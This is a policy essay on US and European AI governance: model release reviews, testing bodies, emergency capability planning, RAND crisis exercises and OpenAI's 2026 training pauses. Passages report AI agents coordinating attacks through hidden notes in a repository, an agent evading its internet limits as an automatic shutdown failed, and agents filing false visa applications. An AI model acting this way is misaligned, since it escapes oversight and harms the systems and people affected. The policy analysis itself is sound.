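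In June, days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of the company's own bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

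Requiring officials to go to court would have protected Anthropic in June, when the evidence seems to have been thin. But it is hard to prove that harm from a model is "imminent" or "catastrophic" before anyone has used it, especially when the developer holds most of the evidence. Congress could instead let officials hold a model back for two or three weeks on reasonable suspicion, and require them to persuade a judge if they want longer. The judge could then consider test results produced during the hold.

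Bills pending in the current Congress expire when it ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The Atlantic Council piece recommends that the administration fix what it can by executive action in the meantime, but warns that the next president could undo those measures just as easily.

### Who should do the testing

The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside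 work, so they don't depend on AI companies' money. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

This proposal is practical because it keeps the test secret and still adds a second opinion. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Pentagon would choose them. The Pentagon has been fighting Anthropic in court since it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A civilian agency could choose the centres instead.

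Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Companies could pay for the specialists that CAISI can't afford, and the body might change its tests much faster than a legislature changes a law. But it might be too lenient with the companies that fund it.

An industry body for AI could find problems at companies, but it would also need a regulator that can act when a company ignores it. American nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the government's nuclear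 regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

### What a month's wait costs

A review delays useful products along with dangerous ones. OpenAI complained that the delay to GPT-5.6 made cyber defenders lose time too. At METR's latest doubling time, the frontier time horizon grows by about a fifth in one month. America's drug regulator aims to decide on most new medicines within about ten months of accepting an application. If reviews of AI models took that long, the horizon would grow almost sevenfold in the meantime, and models would be obsolete by the time they were approved.

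Thirty days is a reasonable compromise. Closed frontier models led the best open ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, and a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. It also gives testers time to build proper software around the model, which took AISI's staff two weeks in one experiment. But thirty days is a maximum, with no published minimum, and the value of a review depends on how much of that time the government uses.

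### Secrecy and political misuse

Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the timetable, the name of the official in charge or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for the partners based on what an organisation does, which would let a rural hospital, for example, find out whether it qualifies without hiring a lobbyist.

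Tech Policy Press argues that even a classified threshold should be only an initial screen. Officials would also test for dangerous abilities, check for important changes made after the main training, and consider how widely the company plans to release the model. They could describe most of this process publicly without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines a White House that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other. In another scenario, the White House delays a company's model but lets a rival go ahead because the president's family has invested in it. There is no evidence that either has happened. Just Security describes a less dramatic risk, in which the government and a few large companies write the rules together and use them to keep smaller competitors out.

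The evidence is mixed on whether a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June export controls. The Pentagon's dispute with the company was already in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. But the administration also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, though it had no such dispute with OpenAI, and Conner concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Written reasons for such decisions would help companies prove a grudge and help officials show that they acted honestly, since neither currently has a good way to do so.

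### Free speech law

American courts are suspicious of any system that makes people ask permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before a ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

It is unclear whether this applies to AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require an export licence for encryption source code, because programmers use code to express ideas. The court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before any court settled the question. A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read. A model's answers have a stronger claim, and Legion Legaltech's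 lawsuit argues that Fable 5 falls under a legal protection for "informational materials".

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts. This would place little burden on a safety regulator. A short hold followed by a prompt hearing would come close to satisfying the *Freedman* rules, whereas the June letter took effect at once, had no end date and left Anthropic to negotiate an end to it. Regulators should also limit their conditions to a model's capabilities, because conditions on the political opinions it may express would be much harder to defend.

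### Models that a release review never sees

A company can use a model for months before applying to release it. Nolan reports that at a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. A review in the 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent any of this.

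The August framework addresses internal use only by limiting employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. For a few weeks, that could stop a company from using the model to build its successor. It might also keep out the engineers who would have to fix any problems the reviewers find. Rozenshtein noticed this risk in June, when the export controls barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from their own model.

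The framework also moves the review later. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible and not to send early versions. Later review makes the results more accurate, because safeguards and abilities can change in the final weeks, but it lengthens the period in which only the developer knows what the model can do.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. Officials could also start a confidential review when a company first gives a new model to its staff for real work, then repeat only the safeguard tests before launch. This would not delay the launch, and it would give the government months, rather than 30 days, to prepare.

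## Planning for an AI emergency

If a model causes a crisis before any government review has begun, officials have to rely on the legal powers, staff and contacts they already have. Emergency planners try to work out in advance what those should be.

### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Most governments start with a risk register, a list of possible disasters scored on likelihood and impact. In effect, they rank each risk by its expected harm:

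expected harm = probability × impact

Ranking risks by expected harm works fairly well for floods, which have decades of records behind them. If a flood that would kill 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, its expected harm is 10 deaths a year. Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Its expected harm is then between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year, which could equal the flood's or be a thousand times greater, depending on which expert officials believe.

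The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out many such risks. It excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risks rated less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Two years is a long time in AI, since METR's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold over two years at its latest doubling rate. The UK also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

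Governments can rank a risk highly and still plan for it poorly. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials did not plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The forecasters had been nearly right, but officials had tied the plans too closely to influenza.

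### Planning by capability

In capability-based planning, officials work out what the government must be able to do across many crises. Armed forces have planned this way for decades. The UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 kinds of emergency response but has no set of AI scenarios to test them against. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to create one.

The researchers begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks or accidents, and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each combination. This stops planners from picking only the crises they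 already have in mind. An older American set of 15 scenarios shows the danger, because 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from the set.

The researchers then write each government capability as an action on a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three screening questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this action?
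- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the action's effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) and its externalities, or harm to others, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe). Each scenario has a severity score from 1 (national) to 3 (a threat to human existence).

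The table applies the method to two capabilities and three scenarios, with invented ratings.

| Action and scenario | Severity | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | No regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise departments: escaped model | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Mobilise departments: hospital hack | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
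| Mobilise departments: engineered virus | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Cut off computing power: escaped model | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Cut off computing power: hospital hack | 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Cut off computing power: engineered virus | 2 | No | – | – | – | – | Fail | Fail |

The last two columns are decision rules. An action passes "no regret" if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. It passes "worst case" if it is necessary, it scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and the scenario has a severity of 3.

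Mobilising departments passes the no-regret rule in all three scenarios, but cutting off computing power passes in only one. A government that followed only this rule might never prepare the cut-off, even though it is the only action here that could change the course of the escaped-model crisis. Under the worst-case rule, the two actions tie. The "deployable" column doesn't affect either result, but it shows that officials would have to arrange the cut-off beforehand.

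### What the pilot found

In a pilot of the method, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how likely a crisis is or how much risk it will accept. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models passed in 32%.

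The raters thought a government would usually need to prepare a capability in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with only half of them might be little better off than one with none.

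Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are illustrative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. With 28 scenarios, the full table would have 1,820 cells and need up to 9,100 judgements from each complete set of raters. Experts may also disagree about actions that no government has ever tried.

The method partly relies on forecasting too. It ranks actions by the share of scenarios in which they pass, giving every scenario equal weight, so whoever chooses the scenarios influences the ranking. The raters also assumed a generically competent government, and the method does not specify when to spend money on a capability. Still, it produces a list of things to build, which neither the risk register nor GO-Science's AI scenarios provide.

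Two of the researchers' recommendations would cost little. Governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and they could check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. No British body is currently responsible for working out which capabilities the government would need across its departments in an AI crisis.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

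RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs exercises in which officials rehearse AI emergencies. Each exercise lasts two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation and usually play the president's most senior national security advisers. A facilitator presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the group debates what to recommend. The situation then changes in a second turn, usually for the worse.

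In an early account, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. Philanthropic gifts pay for part of the work.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one simulated crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

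The players first stalled over who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but had no list of them and doubted that the government could co-ordinate a shutdown. In two runs they disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy robots, because doing so might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

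Participants found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every run, they wanted a channel for discussing a rogue AI with China to be set up before any crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a slower crisis. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already reached it and asks for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. But they could not verify the company's claim, and they disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted action so fast that it would bypass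 the government's normal procedures.

European officials had similar trouble. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran an exercise once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong one. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the players lost the leverage they had over the first developer.

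An exercise like this is a good way to find a missing phone number or legal power. It is weak evidence about which response would work, because RAND writes the scenario and nobody can observe what a real AI would do next. The players were also less senior than the roles they played. Only 17 of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, which would show whether those capabilities change the players' decisions.

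### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy for surviving such crises. They argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, and they do not propose a way to win the race or slow it. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that leaders keep as many options as possible.

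The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, which put pressure on leaders to act quickly. By the late 1960s both had weapons that would survive a first strike, so their leaders could wait. Mueller said on a RAND podcast (2026) that the AI race is more like shooting rapids than rowing in a regatta, because much of the task is to stay afloat.

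In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues favour a more aggressive approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter any bid for sole dominance of AI by threatening to sabotage it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The dispute depends largely on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If the first country to reach AGI could permanently disarm the others, better defences would not reassure them. If its lead would be temporary or uneven, sabotage would risk a war for little gain.

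Rideout has drawn little direct criticism. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog post, praises it for recognising that fear of falling permanently behind can itself cause conflict. One possible objection is that Frelinger and Mueller define AGI loosely, though Mueller replies that most of their argument applies to any much more advanced AI. Another is that they may underestimate governments' power. Mueller said Washington has limited ability to influence the technology's progress, but the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in one evening.

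### A preparedness report for Europe

European governments have less influence over frontier developers, so part of their problem is dependence. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* warns that the EU may have to choose between relying heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. It recommends that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

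The new report would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. RAND's researchers do not claim to know when AGI will arrive.

Sceptics doubt that AI is close to human-level reasoning. After von der Leyen said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, a group of scientists publicly asked her to retract the claim, which they considered marketing by AI companies. Their objection is weaker now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the case for a preparedness report does not depend on her date being right. The bigger problem may be that the report's recommendations are not carried out. One think tank calculated that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of Draghi's recommendations after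 a year. A second report of that kind would be more useful if it named who had to act and by when.

### OpenAI's pauses as a test case

OpenAI twice paused some of its frontier work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Governments can use these real cases to test whether any public body would have known about a dangerous development, had the authority to stop it and been able to act in time.

OpenAI's first pause in training followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest level of cyber risk on the company's scale. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training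 for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in an account that does not mention any public body.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training exercise. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August the company had said staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. After the incident, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October (EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*).

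The table shows what the most relevant public bodies could have done.

| Body | How it might have known | Power to stop the training |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Periodic risk summaries; state law probably did not require a report of the July break-in | None |
| California's attorney general | Public disclosures, then a subpoena | Only through a court |
| CAISI | Only if OpenAI told it | None |
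| US Commerce Department | Only if someone told it | Could try to restrict foreigners' access, on a doubtful legal basis |
| EU AI Office | Could request information | Uncertain for a model not yet on the market |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Did not exist until 4 October | None announced |

OpenAI may have told officials more in private, but none of these bodies clearly had all three of the information, the authority and the ability to act quickly. The decision to stop was the company's, and so was the decision to restart, because its safety reviews go to an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

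California has since acted, but slowly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and says it has not answered detailed questions about similar attacks. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. A court case can punish negligence and force changes, but it can't contain an agent that has already escaped.

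Even a well-equipped regulator would rarely be the first to stop a training run, because an alert reaches company staff first. The regulator's work would start a few hours later, when officials could confirm that the run had stopped, warn the owners of affected systems, find out whether other developers had the same weakness, and decide whether the company had fixed enough to restart. The restart decision matters because safety measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a competitor that skipped it would save a lot of money.

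Companies don't always know about an incident themselves. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Anthropic detected a series of such incidents only in late September, according to Polish radio station RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In response, the Super Intelligence Force called notification and repair mandatory but specified no penalty.

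A bill backed by Representative Ted Lieu would create a clearer procedure. Companies would have to report incidents and have a formal plan for responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to the Hungarian report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (Mandiner, 2026). Graded steps would suit a case like OpenAI's, in which customers could safely keep using existing products while training stopped. But Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, said there is "no magical kill switch" that would also stop foreign rivals (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

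### Defences that are useful in any future

Some preparations would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Hospitals already face cyberattacks, so tested backups and a way to work without the network would help them whether the attacker was a person or an AI. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends stronger critical infrastructure, more AI experts in government and continued exercises. The European officials wanted to know in advance how exposed their systems were, because they needed that information to decide what to protect first.

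The US government has begun some of this work. Trump's June order called for new cyber directives within 30 days and for defensive AI tools to reach state and local governments, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). In July the White House set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share the software flaws they find (The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). The group includes developers of open models, which the August review framework leaves out. Sharing information about flaws helps only if someone repairs them, and a small water company may have nobody to do it.

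Biological defence is also useful however AI develops, because natural outbreaks will continue. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses, for example, can reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise it, whatever the virus's origin.

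*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of competing in AI, which may make spending on them easier to defend to people who care mainly about beating China. But it would be a mistake to fund only the measures that are easiest to defend. In the Mengesha pilot, existing institutions could already meet some of the demands of cyber and biological crises, and the largest gaps were in responding to loss of control and concentration of power. Hospital backups and sewage tests, for example, would not give a government a way to cut off an escaped model.

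### The danger of emergency powers

The power to shut down computer systems quickly would also be useful to a government that wanted to silence its opponents. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, players worried about the civil-rights and security risks of putting shutdown switches in many networked products. A hacker who got control of the switches could cause the disaster they were meant to prevent.

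The capability ratings only partly address this. Their externalities score counts harm to bystanders, and one decision rule allows only actions that have no downside for the state beyond the money and effort they take. But the raters assume that a government acts in good faith, even though one of their four kinds of crisis is a concentration of power, which a government might itself be causing.

Governments have misused emergency powers before. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit. The emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament then wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. In the United States, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019.

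Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has better safeguards. Emergency regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use the Act during COVID-19. They relied mainly on public health laws that let them impose many restrictions before Parliament had voted. Safeguards in one law therefore offer little protection if ministers can use a less strict law instead.

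An emergency power over AI could follow the British time limits and apply only to a named model or training run. It would need the same written reasons and prompt court hearing as a hold on a model's release, and an outside inspector would keep a record of every order. The law should also stop ministers from using export controls or another general law to get around these limits.
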